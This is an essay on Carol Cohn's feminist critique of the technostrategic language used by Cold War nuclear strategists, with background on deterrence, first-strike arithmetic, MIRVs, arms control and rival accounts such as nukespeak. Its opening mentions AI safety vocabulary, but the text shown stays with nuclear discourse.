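# Technostrategic language: the feminist and critical case against how nuclear strategists talked, and whether it applies to AI safety

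## Nuclear strategists, deterrence and arms control: the background

Technostrategic language is the specialized vocabulary American strategists used to discuss nuclear war during the Cold War. Carol Cohn coined the term in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), after spending a year among them. It covers their ways of thinking as well as their words, because they reasoned with technological methods such as systems analysis and game theory (the mathematics of situations where each side's best move depends on what the other side does). Cohn argued that this language changed what its speakers could think and made the nuclear buildup seem reasonable. Feminist and critical scholars later extended the charge to arms control, the effort to make rivalry between armed states safer by agreement. Some critics now bring a similar charge against the vocabulary that AI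 companies and researchers use to describe and measure severe risks from advanced AI.

### The defense intellectuals

Defense intellectuals were civilian experts, nearly all of them men, who produced the theory behind American nuclear policy. They typically moved between government posts, universities and think tanks. Their best-known home was the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. According to RAND's own history, *Deterrence* (Long 2008), it began at the end of the Second World War, when General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the Army Air Forces wanted to keep the military's access to the country's best minds and helped persuade the Douglas Aircraft Company to set up a research project. The project became a nonprofit independent of Douglas in 1948, but the US Air Force was still its only client through the 1950s.

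RAND specialised in systems analysis, which Time magazine described as tackling very complex projects by relating every component to the others. In practice, this often meant comparing costs and effects for both sides of a conflict. For example, a RAND analyst asking whether to spread bombers over more airfields would compare the cost of each new base with the much smaller amount the Soviet Union would have to spend on one more warhead to destroy it.

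Many of the strategists went from advising the government to working in it in 1961, when Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, hired them from RAND. One of them, William Kaufmann, served under seven defense secretaries and drafted so many of their speeches and memoranda that he called himself a ghost-writer (Li 2016). Kaufmann later taught at MIT, and Long reports that while there he suggested the word "countervailing", which the Carter administration used for its nuclear strategy. Thomas Schelling, an economist and game theorist, taught at Yale, joined RAND in 1959 and went on to Harvard, according to the biographical note in his *La diplomazia della violenza*. James Schlesinger directed strategic studies at RAND before he ran the Pentagon in the 1970s. Long says that RAND's research had a profound influence on American strategy from 1961 onwards. RAND published the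 book, so a reader may want to discount that somewhat, but these careers do show that some of the same men wrote both theory and policy.

### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return. Bernard Brodie, who later worked at RAND, stated the idea in 1946 when he wrote that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars and from then on had to be to avert them. In a 1961 budget message, Kennedy said that potential aggressors had to know that enough American forces would survive their attack to inflict unacceptable losses on them. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted the message as one of the most authoritative statements of the policy.

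A deterrent threat needs both the means to do harm and a believable intention to use them. A country's threat to answer an attack on its own cities is easy to believe, but a threat made to protect allies, which strategists call extended deterrence, is much less so. Once Soviet missiles could reach Washington, Moscow had reason to doubt that the United States would start a nuclear war over Berlin. Much of the later jargon, such as "flexible response" and "limited nuclear options", came from attempts to find threats smaller than all-out war that an American president might plausibly carry out.

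A **first strike** is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire, and a **second strike** is retaliation with whatever survives. The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter made the distinction central to the field. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he argued that deterrence depends on the force a country would have left after the worst attack its enemy could make, which may be very little even if its peacetime arsenal looks large. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten obsolete bombers with a hydrogen bomb each, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in strong shelters at ten separate places, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving such an attack. Any survivors would still need an order to retaliate, enough fuel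 to arrive, a way through the air defences and a target they could destroy.

Strategists also sort attacks by target. **Counterforce** attacks are aimed at the enemy's weapons and command centres, as when an American missile destroys a Soviet missile in its silo. **Countervalue** attacks are aimed at cities and industry. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked, about countervalue targeting, whether it would be enough to aim at cities alone and guarantee only small damage, "say, 10 million Russian dead". The type of target is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Cohn cites official estimates that a counterforce attack of the kind its planners called surgically clean would kill between 2 million and 50 million people, depending on the agency and its assumptions.

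**MIRVs**, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, are warheads that travel on one missile and then separate to strike different targets. Russia's SS-18 carries ten, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The American MX missile of the 1980s could also carry ten, and Cohn puts their combined explosive power at roughly 250 to 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

MIRVs add destructive power, but they also make striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, neither side can disarm the other, because that would take 200 warheads and each side has only 100. If every missile carries ten, an attacker can target all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a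 reason to fire before the other does.

**Strategic stability** is a balance of forces that removes that temptation because neither side gains by striking first. Two enemies that each keep their missiles on submarines the other cannot find are stable in this sense, however bad their relations. By this standard, a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles is dangerous, because it tempts its owner to shoot first and frightens the enemy into doing the same. Strategists who sincerely wanted to prevent war could therefore find a less accurate missile reassuring, and recommend it, because all it could do was kill civilians in revenge.

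### Arms control and disarmament

A country can upset stability while trying only to protect itself. Strategists call this the security dilemma. If country A adds weapons for its own safety, country B feels less safe and adds some too, which gives A grounds to add more. Around 1960, a small circle of mostly American scholars worked out arms control theory, an attempt to manage this problem between governments that would remain enemies.

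The most widely used definition of arms control, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk in *Defining Arms Control* (2009), comes from Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Schelling and Halperin began by observing that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, hold down the costs and risks of competing in weapons, and limit the violence if war comes. Arms control consists of agreements that serve those shared interests, and Schelling and Halperin presented it as an enlargement of military strategy. Hedley Bull, who published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year, also understood arms control as military cooperation between antagonistic states.

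Arms control, unlike disarmament, may leave the weapons in place. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, conceded that the level of armament would not necessarily fall, at least by some measures. An agreement under which both sides replaced exposed bombers with a larger number of well-hidden missiles could succeed as arms control, but it would not be disarmament. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required the destruction of warheads, and have ignored short-range weapons and those in storage.

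### The size of the arsenals

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986, but its size is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) put it at a little over 40,700 warheads. Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, put it at 45,000, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. The two figures may differ mainly in which warheads they include. Brookings lists 4,277 Soviet warheads separately for 1986, and adding these to the Carnegie figure gives almost exactly 45,000.

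Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads, also in 1986. That total fits the higher Soviet figure better. The United States had 23,317 warheads that year, so the lower Soviet figure would leave more than 6,000 for all other countries, but Kristensen and Norris estimate that the seven other nuclear states had built fewer than 4,000 in total by 2013.

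The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The total was about 83 per cent below its peak, and most of the decline happened in the 1990s. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while nuclear states deploy new ones faster. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

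### What feminist and critical security studies ask

Conventional strategic studies takes the state and its military rivals as given and asks how the state can use or threaten force to make itself safe. Critical security studies, a family of approaches, questions those starting points. It asks whether the safety that counts is that of governments or of the people who live under them and under their enemies. It also asks who gets to declare something a threat and what the declaration allows them to do. Presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable is often called securitization. Feminist security studies adds questions about how ideas of manliness and womanliness help to prepare societies for war, and why some ways of talking pass for rational while others pass for emotional and drop out of the discussion. The make-up of the field made the last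 question relevant. Arms Control Wonk (2019) notes that one of the founding volumes of arms control theory listed just two women among its participants, and that the others were white men. Arms control specialists and peace researchers had already criticized the strategists during the Cold War, but within limits. Buzan and Hansen (2009), in *The Cold War challenge to national security*, observe that even the peace researchers who worked on arms control kept the focus on military matters and external threats, and that most of them thought the superpower rivalry could be eased but not ended.

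### Three claims about language

Critics of nuclear language usually make three separate claims, and Cohn makes all three. Each needs different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the language hides horror. "Clean bombs" are hydrogen bombs that release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, and "collateral damage" usually means dead people. Anyone can compare such terms with what they refer to, but it takes experiments to find out whether the terms make people picture less or object less. The strategists also used blunter words. Long points out that "terror" and "fear" were common in RAND's work, and that Herman Kahn, the best-known popularizer of nuclear strategy, put "frightening" first in his list of the qualities a deterrent should have.

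Another claim is that the language changes the people who learn it, so that over time certain thoughts come easily to them and others hardly at all. Cohn says this happened to her. Supporting the claim in general would require observing people before and after their training, and separating the effect of the words from that of new facts, new colleagues and a new career. An analyst might say "countervalue" for thirty years and still picture a burning city every time, in which case the euphemism would not have changed the analyst's thinking.

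The remaining claim is that the language justifies policy to others. Cohn writes that the defense intellectuals' theory "informs and legitimates" American nuclear practice. Theory informs policy if officials build different weapons because of it, and legitimates policy if it makes their decisions appear justified, even if the real reasons were budgets, rivalry between the armed services or domestic politics. Legitimation also depends on the audience. When President Reagan named the MX missile "the Peacekeeper", defense analysts scorned the name, but Cohn reports that they themselves called it a "damage limitation weapon", on the theory that destroying Soviet missiles in their silos would leave fewer to hit the United States.

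## Carol Cohn's argument: learning the language changes the speaker

Cohn's main evidence that the language changes people is her own experience. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control, taught by distinguished defense intellectuals. She already thought the arms race was mad. In *Motives and methods*, Cohn (2006) recalled that her question, how anyone could think this way, began more as an expression of moral anguish than as a research question. The university's centre on defense technology and arms control offered her the chance to stay on, and she spent the next year there as a participant observer, studying the group by joining in its life. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

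Cohn found many of the men charming, funny and decent, and says she liked them. That makes callousness a much less plausible explanation of how they could spend their working days on nuclear war, and she looked for a better one in their language. Her account has four stages, which she calls listening, learning to speak the language, dialogue and terror.

### Listening

Cohn first noticed how little the words brought to mind. The experts discussed "clean bombs" and "counterforce exchanges" carefully and with no sign of horror. One analyst told her that the Air Force "doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories". Cohn adds in a note that she could not tell whether he meant this literally, because the target list is secret, but he had had access to it for at least two decades, and a shoe factory could be a real target because an army needs boots. He made the remark wryly, which suggests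 he knew that bombing a factory would kill the people working there.

Cohn had also wondered whether she would find sexual imagery, and had expected to have to eavesdrop to hear it, but people used it openly. A professor explained that the MX missile was going into the newest silos because they were "the nicest hole". A military adviser to the National Security Council had written of releasing most of the American megatonnage "in one orgasmic whump". Another professor described India's first nuclear explosion as the loss of her virginity, and asked whether the United States should now throw her away. On a tour of a nuclear submarine, the officer in charge grinned and asked visitors if they wanted to reach through a hole and pat the missile. Patting came up repeatedly that year. Cohn thinks it suggests sexual possession, but she also points out that people pat babies and dogs, and that patting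 a missile makes it seem small and harmless.

The domestic images puzzled Cohn more. Submariners call the part of a Trident submarine where the missiles stand in rows "the Christmas tree farm". A "bus" delivers the warheads, the pattern in which they land is a "footprint", and the president's annual plan for producing new warheads is "the shopping list". Abstract terms would have been enough to distance the speakers from burning cities, so Cohn suspects that the domestic words also make an uncontrollable force feel tame. She also suggests that a world with farms and shopping lists can feel complete, so nobody notices that it has no people. The experts apply words for death to weapons instead. One warhead "kills" another, and if both belong to the same side, this is called "fratricide".

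Cohn warns that nobody can infer a man's motives from his imagery, because he did not invent it. He picked it up from a wider culture in which, for example, a manufacturer could advertise a fighter aircraft in *Air Force Magazine* under the slogan "Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick". She had always found it too simple to say that the men built missiles to prove their virility, an idea the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott had called "missile envy". She asks instead what the imagery does for the people who use it.

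Cohn's evidence makes that question hard to answer. She argues that bland words distanced speakers from the reality of nuclear war, but she also says that crude words, cosy words and jokes had much the same effect. The experts called the aircraft from which the president would supposedly direct a nuclear war "kneecap", and few of them believed he would have time to board it. Cohn argues that making fun of the idea allowed them to keep discussing it when they might otherwise have rejected it outright. She may be right, but if every way of talking about the bomb has this effect, it is hard to see what the strategists could have said that would have counted as evidence against her argument.

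### Learning to speak

The second stage began with acronyms. Cohn had thought of them as a way to save time and exclude outsiders, and she did not expect them to be so much fun. Submarine-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) were "slick'ems" and ground-launched ones "glick'ems". Nearly everyone she watched, including hawks and doves, men and women, enjoyed the words, and so did she. The more conversations she took part in, the less nuclear war frightened her.

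She gives several reasons for the loss of fear. Her energy went into decoding terms and getting the verbs right, which left little for thinking about the wars the terms referred to. Fluency also felt like control, as if someone who could handle the words could handle the weapons. The reason she develops at most length is whose point of view the language expresses. To show this, she compares two descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear attack. In a novel based on survivors' memories, Hisako Matsubara describes black, hairless, faceless figures who loom out of the dust and scream. General Robert Rosenberg, who had served on President Carter's National Security Council staff, talks about keeping communications going in a "nuclear environment" that would include "EMP blackout" (the failure of electronics after the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion) and heavy jamming.

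Nobody could describe Matsubara's scene in Rosenberg's vocabulary. Cohn concludes that technostrategic language can express only the position of those who would use the weapons. Freeman Dyson and Glenn Hook had also noticed this division between the language of users and that of victims. An analyst may be quite sure that he would die in a nuclear war, but while he uses this language he speaks as the person who plans the attack and has no occasion to think of himself as one of the victims.

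The comparison is somewhat unfair because Rosenberg was writing about military communications. A hospital engineer writing about emergency generators would not describe the patients' pain either. To show that the language as a whole offers no way to talk about victims, a critic would have to examine what strategists wrote when casualties were their subject, as they were for some of them.

### Dialogue

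By the third stage Cohn knew the terms and wanted to question the reasoning. She wanted to ask questions such as why the United States needed bombers and land-based missiles when it had submarines that no enemy could find, and why planners focused on what the Soviet Union could do and made so little effort to find out what it intended. She worried that people who plan for the worst case come to believe it is the actual situation.

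Cohn decided to ask such questions in ordinary English, to see whether a well-informed person could do without the jargon. However complex her questions were, the men answered as though she were ignorant or simple-minded, and it did not seem to occur to them that she might be avoiding their vocabulary on purpose. She soon gave up and began to talk of "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", and long, instructive conversations followed. Her plain English may not have been the only reason for the men's earlier response, since she was also a newcomer and a woman, and no male colleague tried the same thing. But many people who have dealt with a profession from outside will recognise the experience.

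Cohn found that when she spoke the strategists' language, she could no longer say what she thought. Her plainest example is the word "peace", which had no place in these discussions and marked anyone who used it as a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which can exist between governments that detest each other. She was more disturbed to find that she had trouble keeping her own concerns in mind, and could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would incinerate.

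Cohn doubts that making the experts use plainer words would help much. She imagines an analyst who has to replace "collateral damage could be limited" with a sentence about the immediate mass murder of 10 million women, men and children, and she allows that this might make some difference. But in her view, the phrase "limited nuclear war" refers to a model more than to anything that might happen. In the model, calm leaders know exactly which weapons have hit them and where, their communications work, and no field commander with small nuclear weapons at hand panics in a losing battle. Describing the deaths in this imaginary war more graphically would leave all of those assumptions in place. An experiment that shows some readers "collateral damage" and others "dead civilians" can therefore test only part of Cohn's claim, and by her own account the less important part.

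### Regime A and the reference point

Even abstract thinking did not seem enough to explain one passage by the columnist Charles Krauthammer. Writing in the *New Republic* in 1985, he imagined an arrangement called "regime A", in which both superpowers had banned MIRVs, leaving only single-warhead missiles, and had no missile defences. Since destroying a silo takes roughly two warheads, he reasoned, neither side would have any incentive to strike first: "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed."

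Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. An attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 of the enemy's missiles and has none left, while the enemy still has 500. Firing only 200 destroys 100, which also leaves the attacker behind, with 800 missiles to the enemy's 900.

MIRVs reverse the result. If each missile carries ten warheads and each silo takes two to destroy, an attacker with 1,000 missiles can destroy all 1,000 of the enemy's by firing 200, and keep 800. More generally, a missile with *w* warheads destroys *w*/2 enemy missiles, so the side that strikes first destroys more missiles than it fires whenever *w* is greater than two. People in the field summed up the pressure on both sides to strike first as "use 'em or lose 'em".

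This calculation does not include the number of people killed. Cohn's notes give official estimates of the deaths from a "surgically clean" attack. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, projected between 2 million and 20 million immediate deaths. A 1975 Defense Department study estimated 18.3 million, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, using different assumptions, estimated 50 million. These estimates are not for regime A, but no death toll would change the calculation's result. In the single-warhead case, the country that was attacked still comes out ahead, by 500 missiles to none, whether the attack kills 2 million people or 50 million.

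Cohn describes the situation behind Krauthammer's sentence. About a thousand nuclear bombs, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, have gone off in one country, yet Krauthammer calls the other, untouched country worse off. She could make sense of this only by asking what feminists had asked of theories in other disciplines: who, or what, is the subject? In those disciplines, the supposedly universal human being had often turned out to be a white man. She concluded that in nuclear strategy the subject was weapons rather than human beings, and that gains and losses meant gains and losses of weapons. This is what she means by calling weapons the reference point, and she thinks it explains why questions about people sounded beside the point to the experts. They would have called such questions separate and outside their expertise rather than unimportant.

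A strategist could reply that he counts surviving missiles because of what they can do to people. If a country has 500 missiles left after an attack, it can destroy the attacker's cities. A would-be attacker knows this, so it never attacks and nobody dies. On this view, the purpose is to protect human lives, and the missile count is shorthand for them.

The reply is partly right, because the single-warhead calculation makes sense as a prediction of what a calculating government would do. But the reply doesn't justify the words "worse off", at least until the victim retaliates, and it raises a problem for the ten-warhead calculation. Suppose the attack with ten-warhead missiles goes slightly wrong and 20 of the victim's missiles survive. The attacker is ahead by 800 missiles to 20, but those 20 carry 200 warheads, enough to ruin any country. A leader who was counting people would see no incentive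 to strike in either case. An analyst who sees a strong incentive in the ten-warhead case is, as Cohn says, measuring the outcome in weapons.

Cohn's claim is too broad, however. Krauthammer was writing for the general public in a political magazine, so his sentence is weak evidence of how the analysts at the centre reasoned among themselves, although Cohn reports that she often met the same argument about MIRVs. She also writes that in a language designed for weapons there "simply is no way to talk about human death". But the casualty estimates in her own notes came from the Pentagon and two other official bodies, so some people in that world did count the dead. Her example does show that the deaths did not affect the answer when the question was about stability.

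### Terror, and what learning had done

Within a few weeks Cohn had stopped noticing what had shocked her at first. For example, she might get excited about a new strategic argument for "no first use", a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war, and spend a day or two thinking about what it implied for forces in Western Europe. Then she would realise, aghast, that she had been working out military reasons not to use nuclear weapons, as though the moral ones were not enough.

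On other occasions Cohn would compare two arms control proposals and see, after some struggle, that both assumed the conflict with the Soviet Union was permanent and some form of nuclear deterrent was desirable. This would feel like a discovery until she remembered that she had known it before she came to the centre and had somehow forgotten it.

Cohn's central claim, which she draws from experiences like these, is that learning the language is "a transformative, rather than an additive, process". One of the men advised her to learn the technical debate first and decide later whether it was relevant, but she argues that learning it changes the person who decides. The choice becomes one between good nuclear weapons and bad ones, and the critic who wanted to stop a missile is now trying to think of the least destabilizing place to put it. She thinks most defense intellectuals and many of their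 opponents hold the additive view, that a person picks up some terms and techniques and remains free to decide what to do with them.

Cohn says at one point that it was "physically impossible" to express her concerns in the language, which seems too strong. The thoughts she lost came back, usually within days, and she went on to write a long article about them. She describes a change in how readily certain thoughts came to her. That could still matter a great deal in a profession where people have to answer one another during a meeting, because a thought that comes days later is too late to use there.

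### Can a "gloss" change minds?

Near the end of *Sex and Death*, Cohn considers whether opponents of American nuclear policy should learn the language. If they don't, nobody with influence will listen to them, but if they do, they risk militarizing their own minds. This dilemma assumes that the experts' reasoning determines which weapons the country builds, which Cohn believes is largely an illusion. She suggests that the language is mostly a "gloss" over decisions that officials have made for utterly different reasons.

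This is in tension with what came before. If the language changes how people think, one would expect it to change how the people who choose the weapons think, and through them the arsenal. If it is a gloss, the arsenal would have looked much the same had everybody spoken plain English. Cohn moves between the two positions. The abstract of the working-paper version says the language "both reflects and shapes" the American nuclear project. By the end of the published article, Cohn says the language justifies decisions far more often than it shapes them.

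Both claims can be true if they are about different things. Imagine the Air Force wants a new missile because the Navy has one, and several senators want the factory. A university analyst then writes a careful paper showing that the missile would improve stability. He believes what he wrote, and twenty years of writing such papers have changed what he notices and what he forgets. But the Air Force would have got its missile without him. The language has transformed the analyst while serving as a gloss on a decision made for other reasons. His transformation even makes the gloss more effective, because an expert who believes what he says will convince a congressional committee more easily than a cynic.

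But "gloss" may also understate what a justification can do. If the committee would have refused to pay for a missile without a respectable rationale, the analyst's paper is one of the causes of the missile, even though it was nobody's reason for wanting it. If the committee would have paid anyway, his transformation is sad for him but has little bearing on the danger of war. Much of the political importance of Cohn's argument therefore depends on how far officials needed the experts' reasons. She could not learn this from her year at the centre, where she saw how people talked and trained, and she offers no history of a weapons decision from start to finish. She acknowledges this, and lists the part that strategic reasoning plays in the thinking of those responsible among her open questions. Nearly forty years later, *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (Larkin, 2025)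 still listed how exactly the gloss distorts policy as a question for future research.

Further evidence in Cohn's notes favours the gloss. Cohn reads Steven Kull's interviews with nuclear strategists as showing that some of them knew, at least some of the time, that their models did not match the real world. They had not lost sight of reality altogether, but they justified using the models anyway on the ground that other people believed in them. When Kull asked who these other people were, the strategists could not name any.

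### Gender and the things nobody says

A person may notice that the discussion leaves out human beings and still keep quiet about it. Cohn took up this problem in a 1993 chapter, *Wars, Wimps, and Women*. Cohn, Hill and Ruddick (2005) retell its key case in *The Relevance of Gender for Eliminating Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Cohn had heard the story from a white male physicist who worked with a group of nuclear strategists.

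The group was modelling counterforce attacks to estimate realistically how many people would die immediately. When they ran one attack again with slightly different assumptions, the number of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. Everyone nodded and said that was great, only 30 million. Then the physicist heard what they were saying and blurted out, "Only 30 million human beings killed instantly?" The room fell silent, and nobody would look at him. "It was awful," he told Cohn. "I felt like a woman." After that he was careful never to say anything like it again.

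Cohn and colleagues attribute the physicist's shame to the way Western culture sorts human qualities into pairs, such as reason and emotion or strength and weakness, and treats one of each pair as masculine and superior. The culture classifies ideas and activities this way as well as people. The physicist had broken a professional rule by mentioning human bodies, and he had done it impulsively and with feeling, so his behavior counted as feminine in several ways at once. Colleagues who agreed with him would have seemed feminine too. Cohn and colleagues borrow a term from the strategists and call this gender coding a "preemptive deterrent" to thought, because it leads people to dismiss certain considerations, or never raise them, without examining whether they are sound.

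The physicist's story differs from Cohn's own experience at the centre. She went days at a time without thinking of the victims. He thought of them suddenly, in the middle of a technical discussion, and afterwards the prospect of another silence like that one kept him from speaking up again. His group was also counting the dead, which is one more reason to doubt that the experts had no way to talk about human death. They could talk about it as a figure in a model, but in that room they could not react to the figure.

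The physicist himself thought gender was the cause, and his remark about feeling like a woman is hard to explain otherwise. His colleagues' silence is more ambiguous, since they may have been as ashamed as he was, and people in most professions are embarrassed when someone shows distress at a meeting. But embarrassment alone does not explain why only some feelings counted as lapses. During her year at the centre, Cohn was on an aircraft full of people who craned their necks in excitement to glimpse the new B-1 bomber, and a man who had missed the trip told her enviously that he had heard she "got to pat a B-1". Nobody seems to have thought that this excitement disqualified anyone as an objective analyst. Gender could explain the difference, if enthusiasm for weapons passed as manly and pity for their victims did not.

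Cohn later extended the argument to public life. During the build-up to the Gulf War of 1991, she heard a participant at a meeting of defense intellectuals say that the question was whether President Bush had "the stones for war". That wording makes a decision to hold back look like a failure of manhood, whatever the merits of the war. In an essay for the Ploughshares Fund, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, Cohn argues that the word "realism" can silence people in a similar way. Her example is Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who explained in 2017 why the United States was staying out of talks on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. Haley said that as a mother and a daughter she wanted nothing more for her family than a world without nuclear weapons, but that one had to be realistic. In Cohn's reading, Haley acknowledged concern for human life as a womanly feeling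 but ruled it out as a basis for policy.

Cohn's theory is consistent with a woman saying this. Cohn insists that she is writing about ideas of gender, not the sex of policymakers, and she does not claim that men choose weapons to prove themselves or that women would choose differently. The Haley example is weak for another reason, which is that a person may call disarmament unrealistic because she has thought about how a ban would work and concluded that some governments would cheat. To show that Haley's view came from ideas of gender, one would need to know that she had not reasoned this way.

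### How far one observer's year can be trusted

One person's year is thin evidence for all of this. Cohn worked at a single centre, which she does not name, and she identifies most of the people she quotes from her time there only as "a professor" or "one defense analyst", so other researchers cannot ask them what they meant. A general claim about transformation needs a before-and-after comparison. Cohn came close to one by interviewing students at three points in their training, but the article does not report how their answers changed. The closest it comes is a remark she heard from other newcomers, that after a while "you stop hearing it, it stops bothering you". This is evidence that they got used to the words, but it shows little about whether their beliefs changed.

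Cohn came expecting sanitized talk and had promised herself to stay alert to the reality behind it, so her lapses are stronger evidence that the language changes the speaker than those of someone who had never thought about it. But she was also watching herself for this kind of change, and people who watch themselves closely for a symptom tend to find it.

Larkin, a nuclear scholar at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, reports a similar change in herself. She read Cohn as an undergraduate in 2016, set out to master the language partly as a dare, and some years later caught herself getting impatient with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon, even though she had read Cohn's warning. Hers is a second case, from a different time and different institutions, but it is not independent, because reading Cohn had already taught her how to describe the change.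 Larkin also once saw nuclear professionals come close to a fistfight over the civilian casualties of a so-called limited exchange, so the language does not shut out such concerns as completely as Cohn's strongest sentences suggest. Cohn's more recent wording is milder. According to the publisher's summary of *‘Cocked and Loaded’* (2020), a chapter on President Trump's nuclear threats, this way of speaking "seems to shape" what people can say or even think.

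Musgrave's *Reading Carol Cohn in Tehran*, which began as notes for a university course on nuclear weapons, offers the most serious rival explanation. It accepts nearly everything Cohn saw but disputes the cause. Musgrave describes her article as one person's experience of a small part of nuclear life, written by an American about Americans. He thinks socialization and the desire to belong to a powerful group change people first, and their language changes as a result. On this view, anyone at the centre was free to use other words, but doing so meant expulsion from a club they wanted to stay in because "the club is great."

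Cohn herself supplies some of the best evidence that belonging to the group also changes the speaker. She says the thrill of the workshop came not only from the words. The organisers provided luxurious rooms, a large honorarium and a "Temporary Privilege Card" for the athletic facilities, and the lecturers kept mentioning what they had told Kennedy or what Kissinger had said. She also gave up trying to speak plain English because she disliked being patronized. To separate the effect of the language from that of membership, it would help to find people who had learned the vocabulary from books without joining the group, and see whether they too forgot about the victims. Cohn comes close to being such a case, because she had read the literature of nuclear strategy for several years before 1984 and was still horrified when she arrived at the workshop.

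## Other accounts of nuclear language: propaganda, numbing and bureaucracy

In the early 1980s, several years before Cohn's article appeared, linguists, psychiatrists and a few former insiders were already criticizing much the same vocabulary that experts and officials used to talk about the bomb. NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Western Europe, and protests against them were growing. Like Cohn, these critics objected to the vocabulary, but most of them disagreed with her about where it did harm, and some thought the words were a minor part of the problem.

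### Nukespeak and the public

The linguist Paul Chilton adapted the word "nukespeak" from Newspeak, the language that the rulers in George Orwell's *1984* design to make disloyal thoughts impossible. In 1982 he applied it to a variety of English with its own vocabulary, habitual metaphors and preferred grammar. He thought this English had a built-in bias towards justifying nuclear weapons, and that the bias mattered because language affects how people think and therefore how they act. The same year, Stephen Hilgartner, Richard Bell and Rory O'Connor published *Nukespeak*, a book about the promotion of both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, in the United States.

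Most researchers who took up the term "nukespeak" treated such language as propaganda. In *Talking Our Extinction to Death*, a review of this literature, Allan writes that they typically saw it as a conscious effort by the state to make its defence policy look like the only sensible one. Their evidence came largely from official rhetoric. American governments had justified larger military budgets by announcing a series of "gaps" that Allan calls fictitious, including a bomber gap in the 1950s, a missile gap around 1960 and later a civil defence gap. A study of speeches by Margaret Thatcher and two of her defence ministers in 1983 found that they presented opponents of nuclear weapons as irrational and morally suspect.

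In the propaganda account, the public is the victim and the speaker may know what he is doing. Cohn's analysts, by contrast, were mostly sincere, and the language changed the people who spoke it. If the propaganda account is right, officials should be blunter when the public isn't listening, and sometimes they were. A secret target study for the US Strategic Air Command, written in 1956 and declassified decades later, listed "population" as a target. Some 1,200 cities were on its lists, according to *1956 US Document Planned Mass Nuclear Strikes on Densely Populated Areas*, an article on Antiwar.com. But Cohn heard experts use euphemisms among themselves, when they can hardly have been trying to deceive the public.

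The nukespeak researchers also had much more evidence about texts than about readers. A slanted phrase in a minister's speech doesn't show that anyone believed it. Allan complains that one study of press and government texts offered only tentative evidence for its conclusions, and he points out that even in Orwell's novel the state uses the Thought Police as well as language to control what people think.

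Chilton himself made an argument that weakens the stronger claims about language. In 1975 a writer named Vigor had argued that Russians were badly equipped to understand deterrence, because Russian has no single verb that means both inspiring fear and holding back an aggressor. Chilton called this reasoning absurd and dangerous. He replied that people can understand a concept without having one word for it, and that Russian does have a verb for frightening someone off. That seems right, but it applies to American strategists too. If a Soviet general could grasp deterrence without the word, an American analyst could grasp peace even though his colleagues never used the word "peace". That leaves Cohn with the milder version of her claim, that language affects which thoughts come easily.

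### Victims, executioners and warriors

A government's vocabulary can spread without any planned deception. Hook (1985), in *Making nuclear weapons easier to live with*, asked how nuclear metaphors helped to keep the political system around the weapons going, and rejected the view that they were just euphemisms. Using Albert Camus's terms "victims" and "executioners", he argued that the people with the most power decide how nuclear war is discussed, so everyone ends up talking about it from the executioners' side. For example, a shopkeeper in Hamburg who says that "we" should answer a Soviet advance with a limited strike is talking as if he would give the order, when he would probably be among the victims.

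Cohn accepts nearly all of this. She says in a note that, unlike Hook, she finds one source of the experts' lack of fear here. Cohn was interested in what it feels like to use the names, whereas Hook focused mainly on who gets to choose them.

In *Weapons and Hope* (1984), the physicist Freeman Dyson drew the same line between two languages, which he called those of the "victims" and the "warriors", but he was much more hopeful about it. In Cohn's summary, he thought that both groups had valid concerns and that the problem was their difficulty in communicating, so he spent much of the book looking for a common language. He was well placed to try, having worked for the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War and later advised the American government on weapons, and he still wrote with sympathy about the people underneath the bombs. His case suggests that someone can learn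 the warriors' language and keep the victims in mind.

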